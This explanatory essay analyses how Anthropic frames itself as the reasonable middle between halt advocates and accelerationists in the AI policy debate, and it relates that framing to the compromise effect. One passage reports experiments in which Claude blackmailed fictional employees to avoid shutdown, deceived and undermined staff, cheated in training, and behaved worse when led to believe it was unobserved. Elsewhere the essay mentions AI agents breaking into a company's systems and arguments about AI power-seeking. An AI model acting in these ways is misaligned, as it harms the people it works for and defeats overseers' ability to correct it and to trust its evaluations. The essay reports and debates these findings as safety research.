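# How frontier AI developers present themselves as the reasonable middle between halt advocates and accelerationists

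## The positions on halting, regulating and speeding up AI

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues had "sought a middle way" between not building AI and building it too fast. In his view, not building it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states. He called building it too fast reckless. Anthropic's approach is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get AI companies to compete on safety.

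"Not building" can mean that one company abstains while the rest carry on, or that everybody stops. The worry about authoritarian states applies well to the first case, but to the second only if the stop fails to hold. Much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means.

Halt advocates want to pause or ban development of the most powerful AI. Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible with few or no special restrictions. Reformers accept that development continues and want rules, tests or outside checks to bind it. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models.

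### Anthropic

Amodei and former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a public purpose alongside profit, and it sells access to its Claude models. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the preceding offering raised $81.3 billion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends building a technology he considers dangerous by arguing that the odds of disaster are not fixed but depend on how people build it. Since many actors can build powerful AI, he argues, the presence of one careful company can lower the total risk, partly because rivals copy its practices. He concedes that a company in the lead, though it has more influence over its rivals, also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic told investors something similar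 in its stock market filing, which stated that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

### How the camps formed in 2023

The public dispute over halting AI development began in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute agreed and used this statement to support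 its call for a pause, writing that "that point is now."

Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the call for a pause. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not, as The Indian Express noted in its account of the 2026 slowdown debate. Amodei still thinks the pause "made little sense" at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had.

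A signature on the letter was poor evidence that the signer expected or even wanted a halt. For *Why They're Worried*, an unreviewed student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, so the findings can't be extended to the thousands of other signatories, but they show that some of the letter's best-informed supporters were closer to reformers than to halt advocates.

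About ten weeks later, developers did sign a text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the more than 350 initial signatories, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement contains no policy, so people who wanted a ban and people who were training new models could both sign it.

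Accelerationists organised themselves in the same period. Online, self-described "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, argued for building as fast as possible, and in October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought a related outlook to a wide audience with his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. "Doomer" became the usual insult for people on the other side. Some critics are hard to place anywhere on this spectrum. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on the ethics of AI, attacked the pause letter because, according to The Indian Express, they thought it overlooked present misuse in favour of hypothetical future threats.

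### Seven positions, from no rules to a ban

By late 2026 the options ran roughly as follows, from the least restrictive to the most.

1. No special rules. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described its development as a race that the United States must win, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His administration does seek voluntary commitments from companies, and Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that it relies on those in place of binding safety rules.

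2. Disclosure. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and report what they find, but nobody could stop a release on the strength of the report. By Amodei's account Anthropic has long asked for risk assessment requirements on commercial models. California enacted a version in its law SB 53.

3. Mandatory testing. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Amodei asked for this in November 2026. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

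4. Power to block a release. Under Amodei's November proposal, on UA.News' reading, a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further in a bill of September 2026, under which a developer would need final approval before any public deployment. If the regulator did nothing, Amodei's rule would let the model out and theirs would keep it in.

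5. Limits on pace. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days as an experiment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI's leaders prefer a ceiling on how capable AI may become, which they would raise as safety techniques improve.

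6. A temporary or conditional pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted one with a minimum length, while Sanders and Casar want one that lasts until regulators are ready. Anthropic once promised a pause of this kind for itself: the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes its 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outran its safeguards.

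7. A lasting ban. Sanders and Casar would outlaw superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban. Some of his supporters work for the companies concerned. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

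The order of these positions is only approximate. A permanent limit on pace might hold AI back more over ten years than a single six-month pause. The same person or bill can also support several positions. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 range from disclosure to limits on pace, and the Sanders and Casar bill combines prior approval, a pause and a ban.

"Halt advocate" is a loose label for people whose demands differ in what would stop and for how long. Besides the ban bill, Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, described in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a two-page outline of the ban bill.

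| Who asks | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Congress passes an AI safety law |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026, first part | Development of advanced AI, which Landes gives as systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | A new federal agency has rules and a review process in place |
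| Sanders and Casar, September 2026, second part | Development and deployment of superintelligence | No end date |

None of these would stop all work on AI. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute denied that it wanted a pause or ban on all AI research, and Casar told reporters he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the ban bill is far-reaching. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers what Casar calls precursor characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans. A strict regulator could apply that clause to systems that few people would call superintelligent.

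An objection to one demand often doesn't apply to the others. Asking what researchers would do with six extra months is an objection to the 2023 letter, but a weak one to a pause that lasts until a regulator exists, because that time would be used to set one up. The fear that China would pull ahead is a serious objection to an American pause, but against an international ban it becomes a doubt about whether governments could enforce the agreement. A speaker who answers the weakest of these demands and then dismisses "stopping AI" altogether has left the stronger ones unanswered.

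### Two charges and a rival explanation

Critics say Anthropic describes the halt position chiefly to make its own look better. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to an essay that Amodei published in January 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained of "an attempt to look like a sensible middle ground" and of "asymmetric bothsidesism", meaning an even-handed tone about a situation he considers lopsided.

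In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a reason why a middle course might have no merit of its own. He imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50, a figure Häggström revised to 85 after the November essay. If nobody can see the edge, he argues, the driver has to stop. Amodei also writes of a dangerous stretch of a journey, but his traveller can see well enough to steer. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. The two men disagree about how much developers can learn about the danger while still moving towards it, and a compromise on speed would not settle that disagreement.

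The second charge is that the company absorbs reform while dismissing a halt as unserious. On this view, it adopts critics' vocabulary and demands, or hires the critics, which reduces the pressure for change and leaves it in control of the decisions. Anthropic has adopted embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original and the new date.

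A simpler explanation than either charge is that people at Anthropic believe what they say, and that some of the views they reject are mistaken. Amodei says he rejects a halt because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Alarm inside the company also seems real. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety leads, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" And almost everyone in this debate has people on either side of their position. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI and does not sell AI models, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously and then asked for "a more measured approach".

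The explanations are compatible. Amodei could be completely sincere and still describe halt advocates in a way that obscures their better arguments. Proving his sincerity would tell us about his motive, but not about how his description affects public debate.

One test of whether Amodei's opposition to a halt is sincere is whether he answers the strongest case for one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes up a request from another blogger, Scott Alexander, that Amodei state whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. A plain yes or no would show how much he opposes a halt because he thinks it infeasible and how much because he thinks it undesirable. A sincere opponent would lose very little by answering.

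Timing is only limited help in telling whether Anthropic changed its position in response to new findings about risk or to shifts among the camps, because in 2026 the two came close together. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Sanders announced his proposed ban on 3 September, and Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. The training delay is slightly easier to interpret, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors on 26 October, before the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, but it still came after Sanders's proposal.

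Sacrifices that outsiders can verify would be stronger evidence. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the six-week delay.

Support for binding law is probably the best test of a company's motives. A company trying to absorb criticism should prefer promises it can interpret for itself, but Amodei has asked for federal legislation that leaves states free to go further. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects another motive. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulation only the largest labs can afford to follow would let them write the rules and shut out competitors. Anthropic's actions when a bill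 nears a vote, and its willingness to accept a regulator that could stop its next model, would be better evidence than either essay.

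## How Anthropic describes the two extremes

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes both camps he wants to keep his distance from. It is about the danger of what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thinks such systems could be one to two years away but could also take considerably longer.

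Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay is a companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. He recalls writing the earlier essay because people needed something inspiring to fight for, and both accelerationists and "AI safety advocates" had, oddly, failed to offer it. So he was already contrasting himself with two camps in 2024, but mildly. He faulted both for the same failing, and "AI safety advocates" is a broad enough term to include many of Anthropic's own staff. In the 2026 essay he is harsher, accusing one side of complacency and the other of something close to a faith.

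### The warning against "doomerism"

Before discussing AI's dangers, Amodei sets out three rules for the discussion: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene "as surgically as possible". By doomerism he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and, more broadly, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way".

The two meanings apply to different people. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% may reason about it dispassionately, while another person preaches about a 5% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the labels on roughly these grounds. thezvi, who recommends Greenblatt's reply, calls "quasi-religious" an ad hominem that lowers the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei.

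Harlan Stewart disputes the narrow meaning. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders want to stop the development of superintelligence. Liron Shapira interviewed him about the essay for the show Doom Debates, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart can see one way a belief in doom could fulfil itself, which is if people conclude that nothing will help and stop trying, but he and his colleagues are trying. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he said.

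He puts the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90%, and the chance if developers build it with current techniques at probably over 90%. The overall figure is lower mostly because people might decide not to build it. His view is extremely bleak but not fatalistic, since a fatalist would see no point in the campaign that Stewart works on.

Amodei grants that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. But he thinks that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices" became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that they demanded extreme measures the evidence didn't justify. He doesn't name these people or the measures they wanted.

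Readers have to guess whom Amodei means. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Most people would call that extreme, but Time isn't a sensationalistic social media account, and Yudkowsky had been arguing about AI in detail for some twenty years, so perhaps Amodei had someone else in mind. Stewart complains that nobody can defend themselves when Amodei doesn't specify whom he is accusing. Shapira goes further, saying that Amodei had deep conversations with Yudkowsky and other MIRI people in 2014 and therefore knows the best version of their argument.

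Later in the essay, Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued 25 years ago in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* for "relinquishment", which Amodei takes to mean giving up whole areas of technology. He rejects relinquishment and thinks Joy was too pessimistic, but he calls Joy's essay prescient and admires its compassion. Joy asked for more than most halt advocates do, so the size of their demands can't be why Amodei calls other pessimists quasi-religious. The difference may be tone, as Amodei says. He may also find it easier to be generous to someone who isn't part of the present argument.

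The complaint about science fiction is weak. Any forecast about machines that outthink every human will resemble science fiction, including Amodei's own. He considers it possible that an AI could decide it is playing a video game which it wins by exterminating humanity. thezvi also points out that Amodei opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and runs a company called Anthropic, but these are minor points. thezvi's example of Marc Andreessen, who has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", is stronger because it shows an accelerationist using mystical language without being labeled for it.

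Still, at least one book reviewer shared Amodei's impression of a cult. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Reviewers with no AI company to defend disagreed about the tone, so Amodei's dislike of it need not be tactical.

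### What caused the backlash

Amodei also argues that the off-putting voices made a backlash certain, and that the issue became polarised and then gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, he says, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. On this account, the people most alarmed about AI share the blame for governments' inaction.

thezvi calls this a false narrative. He puts the backlash down mainly to a coordinated effort by "power and economic interests", and also to the passage of time, since each year without a disaster made the earlier warnings look overblown. He does concede mistakes on his own side. He considers the 2023 pause letter one of them, and he thinks several proposed bills set their thresholds for computing power too low.

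Neither man offers data, but Amodei notes in a footnote that the public, compared with policymakers, does seem very concerned about AI risks. If strange voices on social media had put people off, the effect should have been greatest among people who read social media. Instead, ordinary people stayed worried while officials, whom companies lobby, lost interest. That fits thezvi's explanation a little better, although officials may also have backed away because the subject had started to sound odd.

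Scott Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, observed that incrementalists and MIRI both honestly believe their positions, and that each side "coincidentally" thinks its own message is better PR. Incrementalists expect a moderate tone to keep academics, companies and governments talking to them. MIRI's people think the public is sick of cautious messaging and might respond to an unambiguous case. Amodei's theory of the backlash is similarly convenient, because it implies that the tone he already prefers is the responsible one.

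Amodei's warning about a backlash is also somewhat circular. Stewart told Shapira that Amodei contributes to the backlash he warns about. When the head of a leading AI company describes alarmed people as quasi-religious, he makes their demands less respectable, which then counts as a reason not to make them.

In another footnote, Amodei presents Anthropic as consistent. He writes that the company "cautiously advocated for a judicious and evidence-based approach" when talk of risk was popular, and that it does the same now that such talk is unpopular. This describes how a company argues more than what it recommends, so it could remain true for years even if the company's recommendations changed substantially.

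### The "two opposite positions" on misalignment

Misalignment means an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Amodei considers "two opposite positions" on whether misalignment could lead powerful AI to turn against people, and adopts a view between them.

The complacent position is that AI models can't develop dangerous impulses, because developers train them to do what people ask. Its proponents argue that nobody worries about a Roomba turning murderous. Amodei replies that AI systems have already shown obsessions, sycophancy, deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. In a footnote, he says the position is not a straw man, because he understands the computer scientist Yann LeCun to hold it.

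The pessimistic position is that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power or deceive people. As Amodei reconstructs the argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns either a general tendency to seek power or a habit of reasoning that leads it to seek power in each task. Once deployed, it treats the world as another task and seeks power there too, at humanity's expense. The underlying idea, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to acquire resources and stay in operation.

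Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof, even though clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong. He also thinks they assume an AI that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically complex. Models first learn a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from human writing. On this view, later training mostly selects among those personas rather than giving the model a new goal.

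Amodei adopts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of pessimism. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some will be destructive. In a very capable system, a behaviour with all of those qualities could threaten humanity, and he describes the combination as "a recipe for existential danger". His argument doesn't depend on a specific story of how this happens or on a claim that it definitely will. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or just have the personality of an evil mastermind.

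But Amodei's two extremes, that disaster "can't happen" and that it is "inevitable", leave out the people who disagree with him most directly. Almost every estimate falls between them, including Stewart's 60 to 90% and Shapira's own estimate of roughly 50%. By this standard, a person who thinks disaster is more likely than not is as much in the middle as Amodei.

Amodei and the pessimists disagree about whether the danger is probable. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and later that something will go wrong by default. His doubts about clean-sounding stories bear on this question, but most of his argument is against certainty. A reader could agree that the pessimists haven't proved their case and still think they are probably right.

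### Does the danger depend on a single-minded AI?

MIRI replied to the remark about one narrow goal, in posts that thezvi quotes. Yudkowsky argued that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". He and his colleagues used to describe an AI that wants only paperclips, since the mechanics are easier to explain with one goal.

His point is easier to see written out. Suppose an AI chooses actions by their expected utility, which means the average value of the results, weighted by how likely each result is. If it wants only paperclips, the value of an action *a* is the number of paperclips it expects to follow from *a*. If it wants many things, the value is a weighted sum:

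E[U | a] = w₁·E[x₁ | a] + w₂·E[x₂ | a] + … + wₙ·E[xₙ | a]

Each *x* is the amount of something the AI wants, and each *w* is how much the AI wants that thing. In Yudkowsky's example, a paperclip counts for 2, a staple for 3 and a giant mechanical clock for 1,000. More energy, more material and less interference would let the AI produce more of all of these, so actions that gain them score well whether *n* is 1 or 100. Yudkowsky adds that the terms level off at different rates, but extra resources remain useful while any term can still rise. More goals would protect people only if human welfare were among them, in roughly the right form and with enough weight.

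This answers half of what Amodei wrote. He also doubted that an AI would pursue its goals "in a clean, consequentialist manner", by choosing whatever it expects to have the best results. The formula depends on the assumption that it would. A model with a settled character might not choose this way, just as many capable people see that more power would help them get what they want but never seek it.

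One critic, thezvi, thinks that an AI guided by virtues would also conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, and so would one guided by rules, unless its designers made it rather dumb. He expects an AI to lose its psychological complexity as it loses its limitations, just as he thinks people do when they become extremely good at something.

Shapira compares an advanced AI to a car. The steering is its personality, which training can make gentle. The engine is its capacity to work out which actions are most likely to achieve a given goal, and every developer is building much the same one. An AI with that capacity would know about the ugly strategies however pleasant its personality. Stewart adds that Amodei himself forecasts systems that can automate any job and find solutions nobody trained them on. It is hard to see how they would do that without reasoning from goals to means.

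These arguments make it likely that a very capable AI *could* work out how to seize power. They give less reason to think it would, because an AI could know that a plan would work and still not act on it. Anthropic's findings about personas come from current models, and nobody can yet observe the systems in dispute. So Amodei had reason to doubt the pessimists' conclusion, but he was wrong to call it a hidden assumption, since they argue for it openly and at length.

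### Amodei's summary beside the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good check on Amodei's summary because it came out only a few months before his summary and is meant to explain the pessimistic case to a general audience.

Amodei is half right to describe doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques. Once someone meets that condition, Yudkowsky and Soares leave hardly any room for a good outcome. A reader who assumes that someone will build superintelligence will therefore conclude that doom is certain. Amodei more or less makes that assumption himself, since he thinks the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". The belief he calls doomerism follows from combining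 their premise with his own.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't share his premise. MIRI's online supplement to their book includes a draft treaty, which a fatalist would have no reason to propose.

His summary is less accurate about how the danger arises. In his version, the AI learns during training that power is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on another problem, named in their chapter title "You Don't Get What You Train For". They expect training to leave an AI with a complicated mix of strange preferences that nobody chose, and they expect the AI to push people aside because it could satisfy almost any such preferences more fully without people. In a related correction, Shapira says that Yudkowsky and Soares do describe how training could go wrong, but that their core claim is about what any system must be able to do if it is good enough at the work.

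The tangle of unpredictable preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is fairly close to Amodei's own "moderate" version, in which models draw bizarre conclusions from what they read. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the odds of overcoming the risks. Amodei believes developers can do so if they act decisively and carefully, and he would "even say our odds are good", while Yudkowsky and Soares think there is almost no chance with present methods.

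Amodei has independent support for saying that the pessimists lack proof. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The reviewer doubted that they could settle any of these questions conclusively.

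### Who has to prove what

Stewart finds it strange to fault an argument for falling short of proof. In a post that thezvi quotes, he lists four habits of AI industry messaging over the past two years and says the essay mostly repeats them:

1. Companies caricature their critics and avoid saying which critics they mean.
2. They dismiss arguments as too "theoretical", and define empirical evidence so narrowly that the only choice left is to push ahead and see what happens.
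3. They reverse the burden of proof, asking for definitive proof that their project will destroy the world when they ought to demonstrate that it won't.
4. They predict superhuman minds within years while suggesting that this leaves time for trial and error.

The first charge is fair when applied to the "doomerism" passage, but less fair when applied to the discussion of misalignment, where Amodei at least lays out an argument before attacking it.

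On the second point, Amodei does appeal to his experience building AI. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily neat stories fail. Stewart answers, in his interview with Shapira, that any forecast about a machine nobody has built needs some theory to connect it with past observations. Amodei needs one too, since he has to assume that lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Building AI doesn't reliably lead people to his view of the risk either, since some who build it at OpenAI and Google DeepMind later endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban bill.

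Stewart is less fair about the burden of proof, because Amodei applies two standards. Amodei writes that a credible risk is enough to justify Anthropic bearing "quite significant costs" itself. He wants stronger evidence that the danger is imminent and concrete before governments impose much stronger rules on companies that don't believe in it, though he sees a "decent chance" that governments will eventually need such rules. Shapira himself suggested a charitable reading of this, that Amodei isn't convinced and that evidence would convince him.

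But both standards concern how to handle the risk while development continues, whereas Stewart asks what entitles anyone to take the risk at all. Amodei mostly answers that others would build the technology anyway and that stopping or substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable".

The objection about timing is the hardest for him to answer. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, and in the same essay he recommended "limited rules while we learn" whether stronger ones are justified. If he was right about the dates, that left very little time to learn, draft a bill and pass it. He could reply that Congress would not have passed anything stronger then. That would justify asking for less, but it wouldn't make limited rules adequate to the danger, and he doesn't separate what could pass from what is needed.

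### How he treats complacency

Amodei also devotes much of the essay to people he thinks aren't worried enough. He calls it "absurd to shrug" and says that many American policymakers seem to be doing so, including some who deny that AI poses any risks.

He backs this up with Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. When they gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the staff who gave it instructions. In a third case, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, decided it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved that problem by telling Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the training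 environments.

Amodei then takes up three replies that a less worried reader might make.

Some people dismiss experiments like these as entrapment. He answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that look obvious only afterwards, and that the cheating happened in real production training environments.

Others hope that many AI systems will hold one another in check. He points out that developers train them in similar ways, so they could all fail together.

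Still others rely on testing before release. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

The pessimists get less of this patient argument. thezvi agrees with Greenblatt that Amodei doesn't engage with their actual case, citing how he reasons about a "country of geniuses" as if progress would mostly stop there. Greenblatt and thezvi expect such systems to improve themselves and quickly become far more capable, in which case the psychology of a 2026 model would be a poor guide to their behavior. Amodei could hardly call this possibility far-fetched, since he writes in the same essay that AI might build its own next generation within one to two years.

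In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei calls his warning about doomerism "symmetric" to his warning in *Machines of Loving Grace* against treating the benefits of AI as a prophecy of salvation. In the January essay, he lists doomerism first among the things to avoid but mentions salvation only in the footnote.

He names LeCun on one side and nobody on the other. This difference is smaller than his critics suggest, because he also doesn't name the complacent policymakers or the AI companies he accuses of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualisation of children.

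thezvi's complaint of "asymmetric bothsidesism" is about how harshly Amodei criticizes each side as well as how often. He thinks Amodei is hardest on people more worried than himself, even though the accelerationists are much more sensationalist and have money and power behind them. Whether thezvi is right depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, which is disputed. If Amodei is right about the odds, both groups are badly wrong and he may as well correct both, but if Stewart is right, Amodei is scolding the people whose estimate is closest to the truth.

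Amodei wanted to reach people who might stop reading if he sounded like Yudkowsky, and the passage can be read as an ordinary, forgivable political move toward the middle. He could have reached those people and kept his place between the camps while naming Yudkowsky and Soares, saying he thinks their estimate is far too high, and explaining why. Readers could then have checked what he was disagreeing with.

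### How readers retold the essay

One Twitter summary of the essay got about three million views. thezvi, who calls it slop, links to it because its author mainly tried to present Amodei as the reasonable one between two extremes. This is a single post, and its view count doesn't show whether readers were persuaded, but it kept the contrast while reducing a very long essay to a few points.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the policy specialist Frazier (2026) called the essay a thorough account of the major risks and set out to evaluate its recommendations, which he thought might help guide state and federal regulation.

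Despite his objections, Stewart agrees with the essay's simplest message, that AI is becoming very powerful and could end very badly, and he told Shapira that the essay's effect would depend on that message. Shapira was more critical and complained of a "missing mood", because he thought Amodei didn't sound frightened enough for someone who expects superhuman machines within a few years. thezvi has a similar complaint about vocabulary. Amodei discusses the danger that AI systems might turn on humanity under the heading "autonomy risks", and thezvi thinks people who would rather not listen will find that phrase easy to ignore.

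## Why contrast with extremes can make a position look reasonable

An extreme option can raise support for a more moderate one, even if the moderate one stays the same. Marketing scholars found that shoppers tend to favour a product once it becomes the middle one of a set, which they call the compromise effect. Sociologists who study protest found that a radical group can change how popular the moderate groups in its movement are, which they call the radical flank effect. Anthropic might gain in similar ways from describing itself beside halt advocates and accelerationists, whether or not anyone there intended it.

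### The compromise effect

In the standard theory of consumer choice, each product has a fixed value to a given buyer, who picks the one with the highest value. The buyer might choose a new product when one is added, but the addition shouldn't change which of the old ones they prefer.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, doubted that people always know their preferences well. Someone who can't decide how much extra quality is worth may look for a reason to choose one option over the others. The middle option offers a fairly good one, because it seems to combine the advantages of both ends and limits how badly the choice can turn out.

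The clearest demonstration is a camera study in Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992). They gave students at American universities pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 chose between two cameras, and another group of 115 chose among those two and a third, much more expensive one.

| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
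|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Anyone willing to pay $470 for the best camera would presumably have taken the better of the other two if the 7000i hadn't been there. So the 7000i should have drawn its 21% almost entirely from the 3000i, leaving that camera with about 29% and the X-370 with about 50%. Instead the cheapest camera lost more than half its buyers. To measure the change, Simonson and Tversky looked only at people who chose one of the two original cameras, and worked out the 3000i's share among them:

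57 / (57 + 22) = 0.72

The 3000i's share against its original rival therefore rose from 50% to 72%, too large a change to be due to chance. Its share of all buyers rose only from 50% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The experiment is good evidence that the expensive camera changed how people ranked the two cheaper ones, but weak evidence that it won the middle camera more buyers overall. A proposal that needs a majority would have to gain support overall.

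Simonson and Tversky found the same effect in a follow-up where every participant looked over five cameras, including these three, before choosing from two or three of them. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because people learn something about the market from seeing the $470 camera.

They explain it by supposing that people compare the options with one another and weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. Suppose each step up the range adds one unit of quality and costs one unit of money, and a disadvantage counts double. With two cameras on offer, each has one advantage and one disadvantage, so each scores 1 − 2 = −1 and they tie. With three, the scores are:

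- cheapest: (1 − 2) against the middle one, (2 − 4) against the dearest, total −3
- middle: (1 − 2) against each of the others, total −2
- dearest: (1 − 2) against the middle one, (2 − 4) against the cheapest, total −3

The middle camera wins because it is never far behind on anything.

Simonson's earlier experiments, with 372 students, covered televisions, flats, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwash. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant. After allowing for how much each student cared about each feature, he estimated that being in the middle multiplied the odds of choosing an option over another by about 1.9 (e^0.63).

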